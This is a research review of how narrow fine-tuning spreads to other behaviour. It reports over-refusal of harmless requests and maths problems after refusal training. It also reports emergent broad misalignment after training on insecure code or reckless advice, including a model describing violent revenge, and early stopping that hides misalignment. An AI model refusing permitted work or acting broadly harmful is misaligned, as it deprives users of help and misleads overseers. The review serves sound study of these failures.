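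The few-example models may instead look narrow because they are weakly trained. Once a model has memorized four answers, their gradients almost vanish, and the adapter may stop changing before any general misalignment is strong enough to notice. Soligo and Turner's team saw something similar with a weak KL penalty, when some models looked narrow until the researchers scaled up the learned weights. Scaling up the few-example models' weights in the same way would help test this explanation.

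It is hard to say whether 300 refusals would count as "few". Developers usually adapt many layers rather than one, and the larger adapter tolerated more examples. If the trend between rank 1 and rank 32 continued, the limit for an adapter with 40 million weights would be roughly 70 to 230 examples. That estimate extrapolates from only two data points for a different kind of training data, so the true limit could easily be above or below 300.

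### Misalignment late in a single pass

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that broad misalignment can appear late in training, after a model has learned most of the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, training one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Each open model made a single pass over 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or about 43 updates, with a rank-32 adapter on every attention and MLP layer.

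The researchers then gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. A model counted as misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version, which separates the effect of the insecure code from the degradation caused by fine-tuning in general.

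GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original experiments. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds tested. Three others did so with only one seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly misaligned. They measured task learning by how far the model's code-security score had fallen, as a share of its total fall. For example, if the score fell from 90 to 20 over the whole run and was 25 partway through, the model had done 65/70, or 93%, of its learning by that point.

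In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe copy of the model had completed 93% of its task learning on average, and at least 90% in five of the runs. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached 93.3% after only eight updates. Over the remaining updates, the model learned little more about writing insecure code but became much more misaligned.

This seems to conflict with the idea that training favours the general rule because it is simpler, since misalignment should then have appeared along with the insecure code. But Soligo and Turner's efficiency and stability tests concern where training settles, not which solution it reaches first. A model could learn the narrow behaviour first and then drift to the general one, as their narrow models did when the researchers removed the KL penalty.

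The timing also depends on what the researchers measure. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice, Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment increased steadily as the logarithm of the training loss fell. A model's behaviour on the task can stop changing while its loss is still falling, so misalignment that grows steadily as the loss falls may appear late compared with changes in that behaviour.

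Some of the misalignment may also have been present before the tests detected it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour. With three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, close to the 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and well above the 21 to 27% for the version trained on secure code. In that model, early stopping seems to have hidden the problem more than prevented it. Early stopping worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1, where a prompt to be evil led to misaligned answers 45% of the time after early stopping, 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

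### Code and medicine differ

Schreiber and Goldstein did not find late misalignment with bad medical advice, the kind of data Soligo and Turner's team used. When they trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. The last safe copy came after one to four updates, compared with 8 to 36 for insecure code, and one model had no safe copy. On average, the safe copies had achieved only 38.6% of the total fall in training loss. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, which measures behaviour, but the update counts also suggest that misalignment came earlier with medical advice.

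Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to overlap between the training data and the test. Reckless medical advice and many of the unfinished sentences are about harming people, while insecure code is a more distant subject. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that, in a model's internal representations, insecure code is much farther from ordinary chat questions than medical advice is. A behaviour may therefore seem to spread late only because the test questions are far from the training examples.

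Truthfulness and general misalignment changed at different points in training. In the code experiments, 13 runs became less truthful on a standard test. In 11 of them, a copy saved before the decline had already done 99% of the task learning on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell much earlier. A DeepSeek model had done only 5.9% of its task learning by then, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had done none. With another random seed, the same Llama model did 93% of its task learning before the decline. No single stopping point would therefore suit every model and every side effect.

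Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. If lack of capacity caused the spread, we would expect the opposite. But the result for code depends heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among their eight models.

None of these experiments trained a model on the same example twice, so "overtrained" here means trained for too many updates. Because the later updates used new examples, we can't tell from the saved copies whether misalignment grew because the model had been updated more times or because it had been trained on more examples of insecure code.

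Their experiment on GPT-4o separates the causes better. OpenAI did not provide saved copies of the model from during training, so the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the gap in alignment scores between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. Smaller steps alone removed about three-quarters of the misalignment, which supports the large-update view.

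### Going back over the same examples

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did repeat their examples. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice while trying to block the route to broad misalignment. They first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find 20 features that could both cause misalignment and reverse it. They then added a penalty to the loss. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

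$$\lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\ z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

where *z* is the strength of the feature in each model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Features that fall with misalignment get the reverse. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the harmful direction.

Over one pass, the penalty worked well. Without it, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21%, and the model still gave bad financial advice as intended. With λ at 100,000, the rate fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

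Misalignment gradually returned as training continued over the same examples, even with strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, the misalignment rate was about 32% after two passes. The longer runs kept the learning rate constant, whereas the one-pass runs reduced it to zero. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose a constant learning rate so that the first pass would move the model about as far as the one-pass runs had, but each later pass then added as much movement again.

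The model seems to have learned another way to produce the same behaviour. Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze all the layers after the one they were monitoring, so changes to those later layers were not needed to restore it. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced the monitored layer's activity with the original model's as each new token was generated. They also found new features in that layer that could control misalignment, and penalizing these together with the old ones kept the misalignment rate lower.

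This fits the idea that the model tends towards the general solution whenever training allows it. It is weaker evidence that repetition itself spreads a behaviour, because the second pass also doubled the number of updates, and 5,900 new examples might have brought misalignment back just as fast. The model's easiest route had also been blocked, and an ordinary model had already taken that route in the first pass.

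### Three quantities that change together

These results are hard to compare because unique examples, passes and updates depend on one another:

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{unique examples} \times \text{passes}}{\text{batch size}}$$

At a fixed batch size, changing any one of the three changes at least one of the others. Varying the batch size avoids this, but experiments by Joshi and colleagues suggest that batch size can itself affect forgetting.

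The main comparisons changed these quantities as follows:

| Comparison | Unique examples | Passes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, longer training | Increased | One at most | Increased |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, lower learning rate | Same | Same | Same |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, further passes | Same | Increased | Increased |
| Sheikh, repeated or fresh solutions | 579 or 4,480 | About eight or one | Same |

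Only the learning-rate comparison held all three quantities constant. Soligo and Turner's small sets had far fewer examples than their full set and far more passes, so either difference could explain their narrow result. Sheikh kept the number of updates fixed, as did Kopiczko and colleagues, but both studied reasoning, not the spread of bad behaviour. None of these studies compared how far a behaviour spreads with repeated and fresh examples at the same number of updates.

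A developer could make that comparison with refusals by training one model on 300 examples for thirty passes and another on 9,000 different examples for one pass. At one example per update, both would receive 9,000 updates. If memorization confines a behaviour, the first model should refuse fewer harmless requests than the second. If the number of updates matters most, the two should refuse harmless requests about equally often, and copies of each saved after 300 updates should refuse fewer than the finished models. The developer should also check how often each model refuses new harmful requests, because a model that had learned nothing beyond its 300 examples would also refuse few harmless requests.

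## What refusals and safety demonstrations do to other behaviour

Several research groups have fine-tuned models on refusals and counted how many harmless requests the models then refused. Their results are good evidence about the balloon question. The evidence about the maths problem is patchier, and the best evidence about values comes from training on other kinds of data.

### Refusals spread to similar prompts

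In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that models became much safer and kept their general abilities when refusals made up only about 5% of the training data. But with too many safety examples, the models also refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated the recipe on three newer base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals for three or four passes. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The two refusal rates rose together during training.

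Refusals became more likely even on ordinary questions. When asked to describe how a hurricane forms, the smallest model assigned a combined probability of about 10% to a list of stock refusals in the early and middle stages of training. A test that counts only actual refusals could easily miss this.

The researchers explain the spread using Ren and Sutherland's learning dynamics. To keep the analysis manageable, they look only at the first token of the response. An update on a harmful prompt *x* changes the log-probabilities of that token after another prompt *x*′ by roughly

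$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x), \qquad K(x', x) = J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}$$

Here η is the learning rate, *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores for each token, and *A* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. *J* lists how sensitive each score is to each parameter, so *K* is large when the scores for the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way.

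Suppose a model has only three parameters. The score for "Sorry" has sensitivities to them of (3, 1, 0) after a question about bombs, (2, 2, 1) after the balloon question and (0, 1, 5) after the maths problem. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 8 for the bomb and balloon questions, but 1 for the bomb question and the maths problem. An update that raises the score for "Sorry" after the bomb question would therefore raise it eight times as much after the balloon question as after the maths problem.

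In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, this similarity was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes and barely changed during training, so learning to refuse evidently did not teach the model to distinguish them.

### Apologies and reasons

A typical refusal has a stock apology and a reason. Kim and Kim separated the two. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples for ten passes, or about 200 updates. The safety examples contained only apologies for some models, only reasons for others, and both for the rest. If a user asks about leaving a fork in the microwave, a reason-only response warns of sparks and fire but does not decline to help.

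They repeated the comparison with up to 2,048 safety examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused the following shares of harmless look-alikes:

| Safety examples | Apology only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 29% | 61% |
| 512 | 68% | 25% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 29% | 64% |
| 2,048 | 84% | 30% | 65% |

Training on reasons alone led to the fewest false refusals at every training-set size in all four models. The false-refusal rates are high partly because the judge model counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. With 256 examples, the Llama model trained on reasons alone answered 6% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 2% for the model trained on both parts. A second judge model found no consistent difference in safety.

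Training on more unique safety examples did not teach the Llama model when to refuse. When the responses in those examples were only apologies, adding more made over-refusal much worse. The number of examples may not be the cause, because the safety examples' share of the data also grew from 20% to 67%, and the number of updates rose from about 200 to 480.

Response length doesn't explain the advantage of reasons. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, the responses averaged 98 characters, close to the 89 for apologies. The Llama model trained on these short reasons refused 26% of the look-alikes.

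Even a friendly fixed opening increased false refusals. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reason raised the Llama model's false refusals from 29% to 56%. Replacing the usual apology with fifteen different ones lowered them from 61% to 45%, but made no difference in a Gemma model on the same test. A developer who shows a model the same 300 refusals thirty times may therefore do more harm than one who varies the openings, but Kim and Kim always used ten passes and did not test this.

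They also added apologies only to the responses whose prompts contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the Llama model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. It also answered fewer harmless questions about money, 42% instead of 60%, although no apologies had been attached to the word "money". So the effect was partly specific to the chosen word and partly broader.

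The same experiments show how uniform the models' answers became. On harmful prompts, the entropy of the first token was 0.04 for the Llama model trained on both parts and 1.11 for the one trained on reasons, equivalent to choosing among 1.0 and 3.0 equally likely openings, respectively. On ordinary instructions, the equivalent numbers were 1.9 and 2.1. The loss of variety was therefore mostly confined to refusals, at least for the opening word.

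Average scores on six ability tests differed by no more than 2.3 points between the versions of any one model, but individual scores varied more. On school maths, a Qwen model scored 82% after training on apologies and 69% after training on reasons, while a Gemma model scored 58% after apologies and 65% after reasons. These comparisons leave out the models' scores before fine-tuning, so they can't show how much ability the models lost through safety training.

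### Harmless words in harmful requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that refusal training links refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests as well as the harmful parts. They call the harmless parts refusal triggers. In a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, for example, the harmless part is asking for help creating a video.

To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about retrieving documents legally and securely. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose safety training had been largely undone refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included harmless examples, weighted four times as heavily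 as the refusals in the loss, it still refused 71%. That fell to 45% when GPT-4o reworded the prompts to be much less like the originals.

Xue and colleagues then used the rewritten prompts as contrast examples, with helpful answers. They compared these 248 examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from a public collection called Alpaca:

| Llama model | Before training | Refusals and 22,000 ordinary examples | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
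|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard harmless look-alikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The maths result is the clearest case of refusal training making a model useless at a task unrelated to harm. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used 20,000 examples from the same Alpaca collection and reported little change in ability, but its tests had fixed answer options and so couldn't detect a refusal.

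The many ordinary examples did surprisingly little to protect the maths answers, perhaps because the model learned to answer Alpaca-style prompts and refuse everything else. The matched examples resemble the harmful prompts in style and subject, so the model has to use the harm itself to tell them apart.

A Llama 2 chat model that could already refuse had a similar problem. It was trained with a variant of supervised fine-tuning in which each refusal follows a few words of compliance. The share of maths problems it refused rose from 0.2% to 51.2% with ordinary examples, but only to 1.0% with matched ones.

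Xue and colleagues also trained the first Llama model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With ordinary examples, it refused no maths problems, which fits the large-update view, but it still refused 98.5% of the hard look-alikes. On-policy training therefore did not prevent refusals of questions like the balloon one. The choice of contrast examples mattered much more there, since matched examples reduced refusals of the look-alikes to 57.1%.

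Self-written refusals caused over-refusal in another study too. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, collected jailbreak prompts that two Llama chat models resisted only some of the time. They fine-tuned each model on about 1,200 of the hardest prompts, paired with safe responses it had written itself. Refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 55% in the 3-billion-parameter one. Training on the same number of ordinary prompts left these rates almost unchanged, so the content of the examples caused the increase, not fine-tuning in general.

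Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, with helpful answers, reduced refusals to 14% and 19%, still about three to four times the original rates. The training program read the prompts in order and the researchers tested the models halfway through the list, so the models had apparently seen no prompt more than once. If so, models can become over-cautious without repeated examples.

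### Separating the look-alikes first

Contrast examples don't always help much. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the fine-tuning data. On one set of such prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer rate rose from 34% to 53%, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's stayed at 59%. The added prompts came from a public test set and made up only about 1% of the data, whereas Xue and colleagues derived theirs from the harmful prompts themselves and used no other harmless examples.

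The researchers got better results by using the look-alikes before any refusal training, in a stage they call contrastive refinement. This stage trains the model's internal representations at a middle layer rather than its responses, using 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts. The loss pulls the representations of harmful prompts together, does the same for harmless prompts, and pushes harmful and harmless ones apart. It pushes hardest on the pairs with the most similar representations. Later layers stay fixed.

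The same refusal training then did much less damage. The Qwen model answered 71% of the look-alikes and the Llama model 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts was only one or two points lower than with refusal training alone. The first stage presumably reduces the description length needed to learn the condition "only if harmful".

Reducing over-refusal can weaken some of a model's other abilities. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on a set of hard science questions and from 45% to 39% on another science test. The Qwen model improved from 51% to 59% on the first test but dropped from 47% to 44% on the second. For both Llama and Qwen, a judge model slightly more often preferred the answers of the version trained only on refusals.

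### Small sets that instil a belief

If the 300 refusals all say "I'm unable to help with that," a model might learn when to refuse, or it might learn something about itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility with data unrelated to safety.

The researchers wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who holds one of the three opposite beliefs. They used about 343 reactions for each of the six beliefs, and the reactions almost never named the belief. They trained adapters on ten chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, for at most eight passes through the data in batches of eight, or about 300 updates. They kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out situations.

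A questionnaire then described new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Some questions covered topics that were not in the training, such as what the model would do, what it would notice and why an event had happened. On these, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the average was 16.7%.

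Three of the models also behaved differently. When they had to answer, models trained to react as if they were incapable got as many factual questions right as models trained on the opposite belief, so they had the same knowledge. But when "I don't know" was an option, they chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both versions could answer. They were also more likely to give up after being told an answer was wrong.

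A small set can therefore make a model less useful without removing any knowledge, which is hard to explain by lack of capacity. The harm also depended more on how the researchers presented the text than on how well the models learned it. In a Llama model, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet, even though the loss on held-out examples fell by similar amounts.

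The questionnaire results may overstate how coherent the new beliefs were. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score in a neutral context, the shift in the Llama model fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the original shift may therefore have come from the model becoming more likely to give such replies in any context. That explanation works less well for the factual questions, which did not resemble the training data.

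Refusals are also first-person replies, so they could plausibly have a similar effect. One of Kim and Kim's examples hints at this. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained on apologies and reasons apologized and said that, as an AI language model, it had no physical capabilities to fix pipes. The model trained on reasons alone recommended epoxy putty. The first answer is more a false claim of helplessness than a judgement about danger, but it is only one answer, and the model may just have copied a stock phrase.

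The models that Wu and colleagues trained still refused 94 to 100% of harmful requests and gave almost no misaligned answers, so a developer could run the standard safety tests on them and find nothing wrong.

### Sixty-six statements about character

Fine-tuning can also change other behaviour for the better. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, made models safer without training them on any harmful prompts or refusals. They trained the models to give the same response, "I do not agree with this statement", to 66 statements of undesirable traits from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people".

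This was latent adversarial training, not plain supervised fine-tuning. At each step, the training program searched for a small change to the model's internal activity that would make it agree with the statement. It then trained the model to disagree despite that change. Each step included four updates, and the researchers stopped after 30 steps, or 120 updates.

After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests or to five kinds of jailbreak. Its scores on knowledge, maths and truthfulness tests were nearly unchanged. It refused 66% of a hard set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 53% before training. Applying the same method to thousands of explicitly harmful prompts raised the refusal rate on this harmless set to 99%.

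Control experiments make it doubtful that the model had acquired a better character. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on reversed responses, in which the model agreed that it insulted people, and on randomly shuffled ones. These models eventually gave few harmful answers too, but they lost a great deal of general ability in the process. Adversarial training can evidently reduce harmful answers whatever the statements mean, perhaps by damaging the model. With the right statements, the model became safer before this damage occurred.

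Even with the right statements, the researchers stopped at step 30 because ability began to decline after that. A very small, uniform set therefore helped the model early in training and harmed it later. Plain SFT might behave differently, since its gradients shrink once the model has memorized the response, whereas the adversary keeps searching for new ways to make the model fail.

### Training for judgement instead of refusal

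OpenAI has tried to train good behaviour that spreads beyond the training examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in domains such as health, law and business. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computing.

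The first model did better on 44 of 53 independently built alignment and health evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter test, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, it scored 40.0% for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, against 13.6% for the comparison model.

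This is the opposite of emergent misalignment, since good behaviour in one domain improves behaviour in others. However, it provides little evidence about rote demonstrations, because the model wrote its own answers and a grader scored them against criteria for each case. The researchers also designed the conversations so that a good answer needed "more than generic helpfulness or blanket refusal".

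Anthropic's published views are similar. Askell and Carlsmith warn that rigid rules might teach a model to protect itself first, which is a reason to train it on judgement instead of fixed responses. Neither developer bases its argument on a direct comparison of rote refusals with varied, reasoned ones. Kim and Kim did compare apologies with reasons and found that apologies spread further, which supports part of the argument. But they measured false refusals and general ability, not whether the models had become more self-protective.

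### The effect of extra passes remains untested

No published study appears to have varied only the number of passes over a fixed set of refusals and then measured both abilities and values. The closest ones each lack something:

| Study | Evidence on training length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | Tracks refusals over three or four passes | Abilities during training, and values |
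| Kim and Kim | Ten passes over 256 to 2,048 examples | Any other number of passes |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to eight passes, with tests of beliefs | Refusals as training data |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Tracks safety and ability over repeated updates | Plain SFT, and direct tests of values |

Kim and Kim's smallest set, with 256 examples and ten passes, is closest to the opening case, and their Llama model did refuse the balloon question. Without a model trained for one pass for comparison, we can't tell how much of that refusal came from repetition. Gupta and colleagues' result suggests that a single pass can cause serious over-refusal. The rising curves in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* suggest that further training can make it worse, but they don't separate the effect of repetition from that of extra updates.

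There is no curve for the question about a promise to a dying friend, because none of the refusal studies compared a model's moral reasoning before and after training. They tested whether models would answer, and some tested whether the answers were correct or well written. A model could pass all these tests even if training had replaced its old argument about the promise with a guarded lecture.

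## What would predict the damage

Testing every ability, every kind of harmless request and every value after each training run would be slow, so a developer with 300 refusals would like a cheaper warning sign. The candidates differ in how much training they require:

| Measure | How a developer gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed against spare capacity | Divide the bits in the responses by the bits the model can hold | Before training |
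| Closeness of harmless prompts to refused ones | Compare gradients or internal activations | Before training |
| Training loss or token accuracy | Read the training log | During training |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Run both models on the same prompts | During training |
| Scores on a few retained abilities | Test saved copies of the model | During training |
| Loss gap between narrow and general solutions | Train a model each way and compare | After training |
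| Influence of each training example | Trace bad answers back through gradients | After training |

### Forecasts made before training

The capacity calculation is easy, but for any large model under full fine-tuning the result is tiny and barely varies, so it can't explain why one model loses half its maths accuracy and another loses almost none. The calculation is more useful for a very small adapter or a small model with very long pretraining.

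The geometry of the base model's representations doesn't predict the damage well either. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares several geometric measures of base models with the models' loss on general text after fine-tuning on Python code or web mathematics. Most of the measures hardly differed between models, so they predicted almost nothing. Isotropy, which is how evenly vectors spread over all directions, was weakly related to the loss after fine-tuning, but one group of models didn't fit this relationship.

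Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to forecast forgetting for individual facts. They tracked each fact's margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, and counted the fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero. During a reference run, they changed an adapter's weights slightly and recorded how each margin responded. These measurements predicted the effects of other small weight changes closely, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five forecasts of forgetting based on them failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any the researchers had checked.

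A more cautious method worked better. Su and Zhang calculated an upper limit on the probability of forgetting, and certified a fact as safe only if that limit was below 5%. The calculation allowed for the nudges having different effects later in the run. The limits held in all 112 test conditions, whereas a version without this allowance failed in 14. But these runs lasted only 40 to 80 steps, while thirty passes over 300 refusals can take 9,000. They also used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a close relative of the AdamW optimizer that most developers use, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

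### Closeness to the refused prompts

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that the gradient similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes barely changes during training, so a developer can measure it before training. Xue and colleagues instead used internal activations to compare everyday requests with harmless rewrites of the harmful training prompts. They found that the requests a Llama 2 model refused were closer to the rewrites than the requests it answered were.

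Closeness also helps predict which contrast examples will work. When Xue and colleagues trained on the rewrites with helpful answers, their Llama 3 model refused 21% of ordinary chat requests. It refused 55% when they removed one detail from each rewrite, and 60% when they removed several. However, the less similar examples made the model slightly safer, as it failed to refuse about 4% of harmful requests instead of 8.0%.

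Measuring the similarity of two prompts leaves out what the model might answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compare two gradients for the same harmless prompt, one for a refusal and one for a helpful answer. Let *m* be the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the helpful answer. A small update on harmful prompts changes it by about

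$$\Delta m \approx \eta \,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot g_{\text{harmful}}$$

where η is the learning rate and each *g* is a loss gradient. Suppose that *g*<sub>harmful</sub> has a product of 8 with the refusal gradient and 5 with the helpful one. At a learning rate of 0.01, one update then raises *m* by 0.03. If the gradients stayed the same for 100 updates, *m* would rise by 3, making the refusal about twenty times as likely relative to the helpful answer. In a Llama 2 chat model, the harmful examples' gradients did match the refusal gradients better.

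The result also depends on the layer, so a developer who examines only one could get a misleading answer. In the same model, harmful prompts and their look-alikes were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers.

Closeness to harmful prompts can also be a very poor predictor of refusals. School maths problems look nothing like requests for help with a crime, but Xue and colleagues' Llama 3 model refused nearly all of them when its contrast examples were ordinary instructions. Closeness can't predict what a model will refuse if it has learned a rule such as "refuse anything unfamiliar". It also ranks prompts without showing how many passes it would take before the model started to refuse them.

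### Training loss and token accuracy

Training loss takes no extra work to collect, and Zhang and colleagues tested how well it tracks emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three chat models on insecure code, on bad medical, financial and car-repair advice, and on chemistry answers that people had posted in an online forum. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to other questions for harmlessness and for alignment with human values, on a scale of 0 to 100. Even the forum's most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

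Lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice under different learning-rate schedules, training loss correlated at 0.84 with alignment scores on 320 questions about harm, which accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores between runs. On 200 everyday questions, the correlation was 0.51, which accounts for about 26%.

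Small question sets were unreliable. On the 24 questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use, one run could have a lower loss than another and still score 16 or 17 points better. With more questions the gap shrank to a few points, so most of the original gap was probably noise.

Joshi and colleagues found that training loss didn't predict forgetting, since it was much the same in runs with and without catastrophic forgetting. Rofin and colleagues likewise found that runs with different learning rates had different amounts of forgetting at the same training loss. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' because they concern a different kind of damage. A model that has learned bad financial advice more thoroughly has more of that behaviour that can spread, but it can lose an unrelated ability at any training loss.

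For refusals, training loss might therefore help to predict over-refusal but not a decline in maths ability. It also stops being informative early. If a model has memorized all 300 refusals by the tenth pass, its loss and token accuracy hardly change over the next twenty passes, even though its weights may keep changing.

### Activations recorded before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning affects some answers far more than others. When Zhang and colleagues trained a coding model on insecure code, its average harmlessness score on a question about making money quickly fell from 97 to 80. Its score on a question about gender roles fell only from 100 to 99.

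The researchers tried to predict such differences from the model's internal activations before the harmful training. They gave the original model each question and recorded its activations at the last layer before it could answer. They then measured how strongly each activation vector *a*ᵢ pointed along each of 150 random directions *d*ⱼ:

$$v_{ij} = (a_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

A Lasso regression, a linear formula that ignores inputs of little use, predicted each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning from these 150 numbers. The researchers tested the formula on questions they had left out when fitting it. With activations averaged over all the tokens of the question, the results were:

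| Training data | Test questions | Variation explained | Typical error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 1,414 everyday questions | 44% | 19.7 points | 26.5 points |
| Financial advice | 320 questions about harm | 52% | 16.4 points | 24.1 points |
| Insecure code | 320 questions about harm | 22% | 20.8 points | 24.0 points |

Using only the last token raised the figure for insecure code to 38%. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions 200 times, no shuffled version did as well as the real data. Activations from the pretrained model, before chat training, worked about as well. The pretrained model's own harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the fine-tuned models' scores, so some questions were probably riskier from the start.

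The regression can't yet show in advance whether a dataset will cause harm. It uses activations from before fine-tuning, but fitting it requires hundreds of scored answers from the fine-tuned model. It can then predict which other questions that model will answer badly. A developer might be able to reuse a formula from an earlier training run, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. The predictions could also be based on the subject of a question rather than anything deeper about the model.

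Another of their tests requires no scores. They found the 128 main directions along which activations varied among the training prompts, then measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay in those directions. The more a test prompt overlapped with them, the more its later shift resembled those of the training prompts. At layer 32 of 64, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched, compared with 3% for random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%.

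A developer could use this overlap to choose which harmless questions to test first. However, it predicts changes in a model's activations, and those changes may not make the model's answers worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that narrow training on safe answers could also weaken safety elsewhere by teaching refusals that don't transfer well, but they have not tested this.

### Distance from the starting model

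Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how much fine-tuning changes a model's outputs on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. In their small image network, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in activations explained 52 to 55%, and changes in weights 34 to 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Later results are less consistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* reports that forgetting increased with KL divergence when two chat models learned one set of new facts. With biomedical questions, the relationship was often reversed, though with only six runs per model and dataset. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that safety and helpfulness both fell as KL divergence grew. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead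 to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL divergence correlated with forgetting in models trained by evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights and favour the ones that score well, but had no clear relationship with it in models trained by GRPO.

The choice of prompts may explain some of this. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence on prompts from an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. A small divergence on the new task's prompts gives the same limit only if those prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

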